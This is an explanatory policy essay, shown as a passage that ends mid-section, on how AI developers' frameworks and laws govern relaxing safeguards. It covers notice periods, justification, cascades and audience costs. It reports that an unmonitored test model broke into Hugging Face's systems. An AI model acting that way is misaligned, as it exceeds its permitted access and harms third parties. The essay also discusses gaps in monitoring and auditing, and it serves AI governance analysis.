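# Public declaration, justification and notice periods before an AI developer relaxes safeguards

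## Why AI developers reserve the right to weaken safeguards

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish policies on how they will keep those systems from causing severe harm. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a policy that allows it to lower its own protections if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, no longer promises to meet its own highest standards regardless of what its rivals do. One way to limit this freedom is to require a company to announce the change publicly, justify it, and wait a while before it takes effect. Whether those conditions would help depends on why a company would want to relax its safeguards.

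A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of severe harm from an AI system. Anthropic's classifier guards, for example, are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and block exchanges that would help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to keeping these guards at least as robust as the first version it built. Other safeguards monitor what the model does or protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy.

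A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to such harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before release. At "Critical", where a model introduces a new kind of threat, OpenAI must have them during development too. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at Critical for the first time because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios'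 *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Safeguards have drawbacks that can tempt developers to weaken them. OpenAI's new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the system adds roughly 20% to the computing bill. A developer that switched off such a system could use that computing power for training or for customers instead. Other safeguards, such as filters, sometimes refuse harmless requests, which annoys users.

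A relaxation is any change that weakens a safeguard or the standard it must meet. So rewriting a framework to allow a worse filter is a relaxation, even if the developer leaves its current filter unchanged. A competitor-conditional clause allows a developer to relax its safeguards if a rival does something the clause specifies, and the rival's act is called the trigger.

### The case for such clauses

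OpenAI justifies its clause on the grounds that a rival's unprotected system raises the danger to everyone and reduces how much OpenAI's own safeguards can accomplish. In an invented example, three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have equally capable models. Each year 100 people try to get seriously dangerous help from Alder's model, and Alder's filter stops 90 of them. Then Cedar releases a new model with no filter, and 80 of those 90 go to Cedar and get what they wanted. Alder's filter costs as much as before, but it now prevents 10 successes a year instead of 90.

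Ninety people a year succeed, which is an awful total. If Alder drops its filter, the number rises to 100, and the argument depends on those additional 10. Developers call this increase marginal risk, meaning the risk that a system adds to what rival systems already pose, as opposed to its total risk. Alder can correctly say that its marginal risk is small.

Anthropic's version of the argument is about influence more than filters. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped that approach in February 2026, citing a collective action problem (one in which choices that are sensible for each party add up to a bad result for all). If one developer paused while others pressed on, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability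 to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI similarly argued in November 2026 that a lab holding back on its own can lose ground to competitors, according to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

The argument depends heavily on the 80 people who switched. If Cedar's model were a bit worse at the dangerous task, or if Cedar caught and banned such users after the fact, fewer would switch and Alder's filter would still meaningfully reduce misuse. A developer that wants to relax its safeguards has a strong incentive to overestimate how many users would switch.

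The argument also works much better for some safeguards than for others. Filters restrict users, who can switch to a competitor's model. Monitoring is partly meant to catch what the developer's own model might do unprompted, and a rival's carelessness is no excuse for neglecting that. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin reported that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The break-in would have been no less harmful if every competitor had also been running unmonitored models.

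### The case against, and how a cascade starts

When OpenAI published its clause in April 2025, several experts praised the updated framework as a whole, but the clause drew criticism. "The race to the bottom is speeding up," said Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, in a statement to Goldman and Kahn (2025) for *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told them the company was signalling that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone". Anthropic fears that the least careful developer will set the pace if the others keep their safeguards. The critics worry that these clauses would give that developer the same influence, because they let the others weaken their safeguards in response.

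Suppose two of the three developers, Alder and Birch, have competitor-conditional clauses. On 1 March the third, Cedar, releases its unfiltered model. On 10 March Alder invokes its clause and removes its own filter. Birch was willing to tolerate one unprotected rival but not two, so it removes its filter on 20 March. This is a cascade, a sequence in which one developer's relaxation of safeguards causes others to relax theirs in turn.

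This is hard to reverse. Suppose Cedar reconsiders and adds a filter in April. The people it turns away can go to Alder or Birch, so the filter achieves very little. Alder reasoned the same way in March, and each of the three developers can now truthfully cite the other two as a reason not to have a filter.

OpenAI's clause partly addresses this, since the company says it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. That limits how far its safeguards can fall, but the limit depends on the rival. Suppose three developers' safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, with Alder and Birch at 8 and Cedar at 2. Under a rule of staying above Cedar, Alder and Birch could both drop to 3, and if Cedar later went to 0, they could drop to 1.

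So far Alder has been honest, but it could also invoke the clause pretextually, which means using it when its trigger has not occurred or is not the real reason. For example, Cedar's model might have had a filter, and Alder might have based its claim on a few cases in which someone got around it. Or Cedar's model may have had no filter, but Alder's managers had decided in January to drop their own filter because customers kept complaining, and were waiting for an excuse.

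A pretext can set off a cascade just as an honest invocation can. Once Alder has removed its filter, there is an unprotected model on the market, whatever Cedar did, so Birch has a genuine trigger. Every developer after Alder can act in good faith even though the first claim was false.

### What each of the three conditions could do

A declaration is a public statement that a relaxation will happen or has happened. Without it, people outside Alder may not find out that the filter is gone until someone misuses the model, and they can't hold Alder to a promise they don't know it has broken. Whether breaking a public promise harms a company is a separate question, which political scientists study as "audience costs". But a bare declaration gives outsiders very little to check. A company could write "We have adjusted our safeguards in response to a competitor" just as easily if it were being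 dishonest.

Justification, the published reasons and evidence for the relaxation, fills that gap. If Alder has to show how it established that Cedar's model had no filter, Cedar can reply and outside testers can try the model themselves. This works well when the claimed trigger never happened, but poorly against the managers who decided in January, because all their evidence about Cedar would be true. Exposing them would take Alder's internal records or an employee willing to talk.

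A public declaration and justification prevent nothing if Alder publishes them on the day it removes the filter. Only a notice period, the time that must pass between the declaration and the relaxation taking effect, lets people act on what they learn while the filter is still running. Cedar might fix its model, regulators might step in, or Birch might tell Alder that it intends to keep its own filter. During those weeks, however, Alder bears the full burden of a safeguard that it says no longer does much.

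Publicity can also backfire, because Birch learns along with the public that Alder is about to relax its safeguards. If Birch is nervous, the announcement could start the cascade that the notice period was meant to give people time to stop. Whether Birch reacts that way depends on what it wants, and game theory has two standard models for that.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The tables below leave out Cedar for now and show the payoffs when Alder and Birch each choose whether to keep or relax their safeguards. Each cell gives Alder's payoff first and Birch's second, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

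The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects, each of whom does better by confessing whatever the other one does.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Birch keeps | Birch relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder keeps** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Alder relaxes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two AI developers, Alder and Birch, are each deciding whether to relax their safeguards. If Birch keeps its safeguards, Alder gets 4 by relaxing and 3 by keeping. If Birch relaxes, Alder gets 2 by relaxing and 1 by keeping. Alder therefore relaxes either way, and Birch does the same for the same reason. They end up with 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had kept their safeguards.

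The stag hunt, or assurance game, comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag if everyone stays at his post, but who may each leave to chase a hare.

| Stag hunt | Birch keeps | Birch relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder keeps** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Alder relaxes** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Only the 3s and 4s have changed places, but Alder's best choice now depends on Birch's. Alder does better to keep its safeguards if Birch keeps its own, and to relax them if Birch relaxes. Let *p* be Alder's estimate of the probability that Birch will keep its safeguards. Keeping is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, to Alder, and relaxing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so Alder keeps its safeguards if *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, keeping is worth 1 + 2*p* and relaxing is worth 2 + 2*p*, so relaxing is better by 1 whatever the value of *p*.

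The stag hunt becomes more fragile as more developers join. If Cedar is included again and restraint pays off only when all three developers keep their safeguards, Alder needs better than even odds that both of the others will keep theirs. If Alder treats their decisions as independent and trusts them equally, it has to be about 71% sure of each.

This matters for the three conditions because in a stag hunt, information alone can be enough to keep safeguards in place. If a notice period lets Birch convince Alder that Birch will keep its safeguards, Alder will keep its own. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same reassurance doesn't help and may make things worse, because Alder does best when it relaxes its safeguards and Birch doesn't. In that case, the conditions have to make relaxing less advantageous.

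Suppose they do, and that a developer caught relaxing without a genuine trigger loses 1.5 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, relaxing against a rival that has kept its safeguards now yields 2.5, less than the 3 from keeping them. If both relax, each still gets 2, because each can cite the other's relaxation as its trigger. A well-policed clause could therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, which is the better game, but mutual relaxation would remain a stable outcome because neither side would want to restore its safeguards first. Penalizing every relaxation, excused or not, would remove that outcome too, because relaxing alongside a rival would yield 0.5, less than the 1 from being the only developer to keep its safeguards. This is probably the best theoretical argument against having such clauses at all. In practice, though, a developer may refuse to make a promise with no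 exceptions, and Anthropic says outright that it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

AI developers' public statements sound like a stag hunt, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same things, because it gains from its rivals' restraint whether or not it means to show any. Anthropic says it will match competitors' precautions on its most capable models if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors are taking them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hinted at a safety pact between companies in an interview reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist has since proposed that labs adopt common limits on capability and hold at each one until they can monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, welcomed shared measures for pacing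 development in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

Actions that put a developer at a disadvantage are better evidence of its motives than its statements. In August 2026 OpenAI paused training for about two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, which it says hurt its competitive position. A company that always gained from relaxing safeguards wouldn't do that. But one of OpenAI's models had just broken into another company's systems, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI acted from preference and how much from pressure.

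The answer may depend on the safeguard. Monitoring that stops a developer's own model from getting out of control may be worth having whatever rivals do, in which case neither table applies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes to make this true of safety in general. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), he describes trying to make safety something on which companies compete, a "race to the top". A filter that mostly protects strangers and irritates customers looks much more like the prisoner's dilemma. The answer may also depend on the developer. If Alder and Birch would both keep their safeguards as long as everyone else did, but Cedar gains by relaxing no matter what, then no amount of reassurance between Alder and Birch will get all three to keep their safeguards.

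## What company frameworks and laws now require before or after a change

A developer can weaken its safeguards by rewriting its safety framework, or by changing its practices while the framework stays the same. Suppose Alder's framework promises "effective filters" against requests for help with weapons. Alder could delete that promise, or keep it and install a cheaper filter that stops 60 dangerous requests in 100 instead of 90. The rules in force in December 2026 catch a deleted promise much more reliably than a cheaper filter, and none of them requires Alder to wait before making either change.

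### OpenAI's clause, condition by condition

OpenAI's competitor-conditional clause is section 4.3 of the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI is rewriting the framework and may change or remove the clause.

OpenAI's clause on relaxing safeguards applies when another developer has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. Because the system need not be released, OpenAI could in principle invoke the clause over a model that nobody outside the rival company can test. Any relaxation must stay in the same area of risk, so a rival's weak safeguards against biological weapons would not justify weakening OpenAI's protections against cyberattacks.

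OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the trigger has occurred. This is the clause's main defense against pretexts, but OpenAI does the confirming itself, sets no standard of proof and doesn't promise to publish its findings. In ordinary decisions, its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that recommends safeguards, looks at public evidence of rivals' safeguards when it weighs the risk from their models. That evidence can be quite good for a filter, since anyone with an account can try to get past it, but there may be almost none for the protection of model weights or for monitoring inside a rival's offices.

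The relaxation must also not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". Again OpenAI makes the assessment, and it doesn't define "meaningfully". In the earlier example, Alder's decision to drop its filter raised the number of people who got dangerous help from 90 a year to 100. Some people would call that increase negligible, while others would worry about ten more potential attackers. If Birch then drops its filter because Alder did, the total increase is larger than Alder's 10. "Overall risk" ought to include the increase from Birch, but the clause doesn't require OpenAI to count it.

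OpenAI must then "publicly acknowledge that we are making the adjustment", but no rule governs the form, place or date. A sentence in the technical document that accompanies a new model would probably be enough, and it wouldn't have to name the rival.

OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, which requires a way to compare them. Two filters are fairly easy to compare by sending both the same thousand dangerous requests and counting the failures. The comparison is much harder if OpenAI has the better filter and the rival has the better monitoring.

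Finally, OpenAI must share information to validate the claim that its safeguards are still the stronger ones. Showing that its weakened filter is still stronger than Cedar's would also show that Cedar's filter fell short of OpenAI's original one, which is half of the trigger. It wouldn't show that Cedar's model is capable enough to count, or that overall risk will stay about the same. OpenAI doesn't specify who gets the information, which could go to the public, a regulator or a few chosen experts.

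Everyone with a formal role in the decision works for OpenAI or sits on its board. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a designee decides and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The same people handle changes to the framework, which OpenAI reviews at least once a year. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce a revision or wait before applying it, so OpenAI could delete the five conditions and then relax its safeguards.

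### The framework OpenAI wrote for regulators

OpenAI has designated a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its official framework under California law and as the public summary of its framework under the European Union's code of practice for AI. This document sets a lower threshold for what counts as a catastrophe, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

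Section 7.1 contains the clearest duty in either company's documents to explain a change. OpenAI presents material updates to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. It then publishes the changes and its justifications for them within 30 days of the update.

In a cascade, other developers may relax their safeguards before a justification due 30 days after the first change is published. In the earlier example, Alder removed its filter on 10 March and Birch followed on 20 March. If each removal required a material update to a framework with OpenAI's 30-day rule, Alder's justification would be due on 9 April, almost three weeks after Birch's removal. Readers could still use it to judge whether Alder had been honest, but it would come too late to influence Birch's decision.

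The bigger problem is that the 30-day promise is in the governance framework, which has no equivalent of the competitor-conditional clause in section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which can go beyond what the law requires. On that reading, OpenAI could invoke or rewrite section 4.3 without having to publish a justification within 30 days, as long as the weaker safeguards still fitted the governance framework. They might well fit, because the governance framework commits OpenAI to "appropriate" measures that keep risk acceptable and doesn't specify how good a filter has to be. A regulator might not accept treating the two documents separately.

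### Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July and was still listed as current when the company last updated its policy page on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). Under this version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy day to day, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission.

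Anthropic must publish a new version on or before the date it takes effect. That is better than OpenAI's 30 days, since no version takes effect before outsiders can read it. But same-day publication is enough, and Anthropic's version history shows no sign of advance notice for versions 3.0 to 3.3, which were released over about three months. All four entries carry the date the version took effect (Anthropic, 2026).

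The policy requires Anthropic to log the differences between versions, but not to give reasons. Anthropic usually gives them anyway. In May 2025, for example, version 2.2 narrowed one of its security standards. The standard had previously excluded only insiders who were both sophisticated and working for a foreign state, and it now excluded insiders who were either. This was a relaxation, though Anthropic called it a minor revision. Its stated reasons were that few employees would be able to steal a model and that the danger from biological weapons came mostly from users getting around the filters. A security expert could dispute these reasons, but the new standard was in force on the day Anthropic logged it.

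Anthropic's rules are stricter when it relies on a marginal-risk argument. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which describes the dangers of its models and the safeguards on them. If it believes that the risk from the whole industry is high, and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, the report must cover four additional topics:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
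- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits would come from going ahead
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The last requirement is clever because a company that claims it would be more careful if its rivals were has to show that it tried to make them more careful. If the marginal-risk argument plays "a major role" in the decision, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. No other company document discussed here requires as much justification. Still, Anthropic doesn't have to publish any of it a set number of days before acting.

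The rule for ordinary changes of practice is much looser. Once Anthropic has described its safeguards in a Risk Report, it must either keep to the description or report noteworthy departures, generally in a later report. A report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so one published on 31 January could cover the company as of 1 January. If Anthropic weakened a safeguard on 2 January, it could leave the change out of that report. The next report wouldn't be due until the end of July, so almost seven months could pass before the public found out.

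Two promises by Anthropic limit what could happen in those months. It has promised to make "a strong attempt" to avoid lasting changes that significantly increase risk. It has also promised to keep its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as the original ones, whatever its rivals do. Outsiders mostly have to rely on Anthropic's own account of how well it keeps these promises. An external review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if the report covers models able to automate AI research and leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for one. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, judged the reports valuable for transparency but noted that they still largely rely on self-reporting.

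These reports also cover policy changes after the fact. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated research and for biological weapons.

### Commitments that lapse when a rival is careless

Anthropic's policy has its own competitor-conditional clauses, in Appendix A. They work in the opposite direction from OpenAI's, because they make Anthropic more careful in certain circumstances:

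- If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, meaning roughly one that could automate AI research, it will hold back until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If all the competitors with such models can make that argument for theirs, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own work if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay anything.

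Anthropic's promises can lapse when circumstances change. The promise to hold back lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, so Cedar could end it by catching up. The promise to match careful competitors requires strong evidence about all of them, so Cedar could suspend it by being reckless, or just by being secretive. In either case, Anthropic would have to meet a lower standard, and the appendix doesn't require it to announce the change.

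OpenAI's clause is stricter on this point, because OpenAI must rigorously confirm what its rival has done before it relaxes any safeguards, while Anthropic needs only to stop believing that it is ahead. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these scenarios applies. It also notes that it can pause for safety reasons even when none of them does.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

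The other large developers made vaguer promises in their 2025 frameworks. Microsoft promised to publish updates when it adopted them, "where appropriate". Google DeepMind promised to publish substantive revisions as appropriate, and xAI said it intended to publish updates. None of the three set a notice period.

Google DeepMind also warned in February 2025 that it might adopt its framework's protections only if other developers adopted similar ones. This clause has none of OpenAI's five conditions, so it does not require confirmation, public acknowledgement or a comparison with the rival developer.

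Meta built the comparison into the thresholds of its 2025 framework, which reserved the strictest treatment for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Suppose Meta had a model that could help a novice make a nerve agent, and Cedar then released an equally capable model with no filter. On a literal reading, Meta's model would no longer be unique, and the strictest treatment would no longer apply. Meta wouldn't have to invoke a clause or amend its policy, so it would have nothing to announce.

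### California, New York and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the modified version "and a justification for that modification within 30 days". OpenAI's 30-day rule evidently comes from this requirement. The requirement also sets a minimum for Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI if they meet the law's thresholds, regardless of the commitments in their own frameworks.

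The Act doesn't define "material" or set a standard for the justification, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework, so a false declaration has legal consequences. Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or public safety. That exception could matter a lot for a competitor-conditional clause, because the best evidence that Cedar's filter doesn't work is a demonstration of how to get past it, which nobody should publish.

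The duty to publish a justification applies to changes in the framework itself. If a developer whose framework promises only "effective filters" replaces a good filter with a bad one, it may have broken the law by failing to follow its framework. But it doesn't have to publish a justification, because the framework hasn't changed.

New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to follow California's law closely, has the same 30-day rule for material modifications. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

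The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a convenient way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must add a changelog to every update of their framework, explaining how and why they changed it. They must also give the AI Office, which supervises the Act for these models, access to the update within five business days of confirming it. The public is entitled to a summary at most, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

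The shortest deadline in any of these laws and codes is five business days. Reporting privately to a regulator avoids alerting nervous rivals, but customers, researchers and journalists can't react to a change they don't know about.

### How the rules compare

The table treats a change to a document and a change to a safeguard as separate events, because the rules do.

| Change | Must the developer announce it? | Must it justify it? | To whom? | How long before or after? |
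|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI invokes section 4.3 | Yes | Partly: it must show that its safeguards still beat the rival's | Announcement to the public; evidence to unspecified recipients | No date set |
| OpenAI rewrites the Preparedness Framework | No stated duty | No stated duty | Internal safety group and leadership | No date set |
| OpenAI makes a material update to the Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Yes | Public, a board committee and its Irish board | Up to 30 days after |
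| Anthropic issues a new version of its policy | Yes | No, but it must log the differences | Public | Same day or earlier, with no minimum |
| Anthropic changes a safeguard under the same policy | Yes, if noteworthy | It must discuss the effect on risk | Public | Generally in a later Risk Report, up to about seven months after |
| Anthropic goes ahead on marginal-risk grounds | Yes, in a Risk Report | Yes, on four additional topics | Public; board and trust must approve if the argument plays a major role | No minimum before |
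| An Appendix A commitment at Anthropic lapses | No stated duty | No stated duty | Nobody specified | No date set |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI updates its framework (2025 texts) | Loosely | No stated duty | Public | On adoption for Microsoft; no date for the others |
| A large developer makes a material modification under California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Public | Up to 30 days after |
| The same under New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes | Yes | Public | Up to 30 days after |
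| A signatory updates its framework under the EU code | Yes, to the regulator | Yes | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Up to five business days after confirming it |

Under these rules, disclosure appears to be common and justification partial, but the last column lists no minimum notice period before a change. Anthropic and other developers are allowed to publish early but not required to.

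Disclosure of changes to a framework's wording is common, but developers have promised much less about changes to the safeguards themselves, and SB 53's publication rule doesn't cover those changes. Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework is an exception. It requires the company to acknowledge when it lowers the safeguards it requires of itself, whether or not it edits the framework.

Requirements to justify a change are stronger than the guess implies, largely because of legislators. Apart from Anthropic's rule on marginal risk, every full "yes" in the third column comes from a law, the EU code or the document OpenAI wrote to comply with both. But OpenAI and Anthropic have each kept their main voluntary policy separate from their legal compliance documents, and the clauses about competitors are in the voluntary policies.

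### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Microsoft did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a deliberately light-touch pact that formalizes self-regulation.

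The companies agreed to four layers of checks. They will monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and for attempts to break into other systems, have an internal team make sure the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of the board oversee all of it. None of the four layers requires the companies to announce, justify or delay weakening a safeguard.

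The auditor's job is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", in the accord's wording as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). If Alder decides to run a filter that stops 60 dangerous requests in 100, and it stops 60, it is operating as intended. The audit would therefore catch a filter that had broken by accident, but not one that the company had weakened on purpose. The board committee would be more likely to object, since it receives reports from the people who run the controls, but it has no duty to tell the public.

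In the accord, the companies promised to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. They could use these meetings to agree on a notice rule, which would improve on the accord's current terms. The text also leaves open the possibility that its measures will one day become law.

### Proposals for common limits

The companies' own proposals from autumn 2026 concern how fast AI should improve. In September, Amodei called for developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed common limits on capability, which would govern when a lab may build something new. Those limits wouldn't, by themselves, require a lab to give notice before weakening the filter on a model it already sells.

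Later in November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law based on five principles:

- requirements to assess risk
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators embedded in each company with access like an employee's
- speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- pacing the development of the most capable models

The embedded evaluators come closest to providing notice of weaker safeguards, though such notice isn't one of the five. An evaluator working inside Alder might hear about a plan to replace the filter weeks before the change. Whether the public also heard would depend on what the evaluator was free to publish, and when.

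The speed limit is a waiting period. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days after finishing a new frontier model before using it to help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also postponed training its next model from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" and that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work.

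These waits come before Anthropic makes its AI more powerful, whereas a notice period would come before a company weakened the safeguards on its AI, possibly on a model that had been on sale for a year. Still, a company that can keep its best new model away from its own researchers for 14 days can presumably keep an existing filter running for another 14 days, unless the filter is doing serious harm.

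## Audience costs and the force of a public declaration

Most of the duties that now bind AI developers require them to publish something. Whether publishing restrains a company depends on what happens if it breaks its published commitments. Political scientists have studied the same question about presidents and prime ministers since the 1990s. They use the term "audience cost" for the penalty that observers impose on an actor who publicly commits to something and then does not do it.

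### How a public promise can bind

The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1960 that a bargainer can gain by giving up some freedom. Birch has little reason to believe that Alder will keep its filter on unless switching it off would hurt Alder. Threats and promises both work this way. Schelling called each a "selective and conditional self-commitment", a phrase that Levy, McKoy and colleagues quote in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015).

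Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, proposed that a leader's own public could make backing down painful. He modelled a crisis as a war of attrition, in which each side repeatedly chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs audience costs, which grow as the public confrontation goes on. A leader who is bluffing will therefore want to back down early, while these costs are low, and one who keeps going reveals a real willingness to fight. In the model, the side that would face higher domestic audience costs is less likely to back down.

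Suppose Alder's private gain from dropping its filter is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 10. Without a promise, Alder drops the filter whenever the gain is above zero, which is practically always. If Alder has publicly promised to keep the filter and would lose 6 by breaking that promise, it drops the filter only when the gain is more than 6, which happens 40% of the time.

Alder's promise is useful even though Alder still breaks it quite often. In the stag hunt described earlier, Birch keeps its own safeguards if it thinks Alder is more likely than not to do the same. The promise raises that probability from zero to 60%, which is enough. An audience cost of 4 would raise it only to 40%, and Birch would relax its safeguards. With three developers, each needs to be about 71% sure that each of the others will keep its safeguards, so the audience cost would have to be about 7.1.

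Outsiders can also learn something from Alder's decision to make the promise, if Alder already knows how much it would gain by dropping the filter. If making the promise brings Alder 3 in goodwill and breaking it loses Alder 6, then promising and breaking the promise leaves Alder 3 worse off than dropping the filter without promising. Promising and keeping the promise is worthwhile only if the gain from dropping the filter is below 3. Every developer that makes the promise therefore keeps it, and outsiders can believe it.

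But if goodwill were too valuable, outsiders would learn nothing about Alder's gain from its promise. If promising earned 7, for example, every developer would promise, including those that planned to relax anyway and accept the loss of 6.

Companies often write safety frameworks long before they know how much they would gain by relaxing a particular filter, so Alder may have to compare its average outcomes with and without a promise. Without a promise, it expects a gain of 5. With one, it expects the goodwill plus 0.8, because 40% of the time it will break the promise and gain an average of 2 after the penalty. It therefore makes the promise if the goodwill is worth more than 4.2. Outsiders learn nothing about Alder's gain from the promise, since Alder doesn't know it either, but the penalty still reduces the chance of relaxation to 40%.

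### Tying hands and sinking costs

A promise of this kind brings Alder no penalty unless Alder breaks it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) calls this tying hands and contrasts it with sinking costs, which means taking an action that is expensive up front whatever happens next, such as mobilizing troops. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely.

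Slantchev, another political scientist, argues that military moves both cost money and make it harder to back down. OpenAI's two-week pause in training in August 2026 looks more like a pure sunk cost. The pause was expensive, but it didn't make it any harder for OpenAI to relax its safeguards in October.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added two more types. Installment costs come after the commitment, while reducible costs come at the start but can shrink later depending on what the sender does. In his experiments, all four types made a signal more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low.

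The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The last column of the table extends the paper's examples to Alder.

| Type of signal | When the sender pays | CSET's examples | What Alder could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models | Promise to keep its filter unless a rival drops one |
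| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities | Build a laboratory where outsiders can attack the filter |
| Installment costs | Later | Continuing verification of AI systems | Commit to paying for an outside test of the filter every month |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to recover them | Investment in models that people can interpret | Develop a better way to inspect its model, which may later attract customers |

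In a case study on companies that release language models, CSET classed Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as an installment cost that showed the company's willingness to avoid a rush. (Helen Toner, who co-wrote the CSET report, was on OpenAI's board at the time.) Anthropic had held Claude back only until another company released a similarly capable product, so this restraint too was conditional on competitors.

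CSET also warned that signals can be noisy and that companies may think about their costs differently from governments. A company may not intend its action as a signal at all. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic published a 244-page technical document about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release publicly because of its ability to find and exploit security flaws. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic gave selected technology partners access so that defenders could get a head start. The forgone sales are decent evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, whatever it meant to convey, but in withholding the model it made no promise that would be damaging to break later.

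### A clause that is both a promise and a threat

With a competitor-conditional clause, Alder promises Birch that it will keep its filter if Birch keeps its own, and threatens to drop its filter if Birch doesn't.

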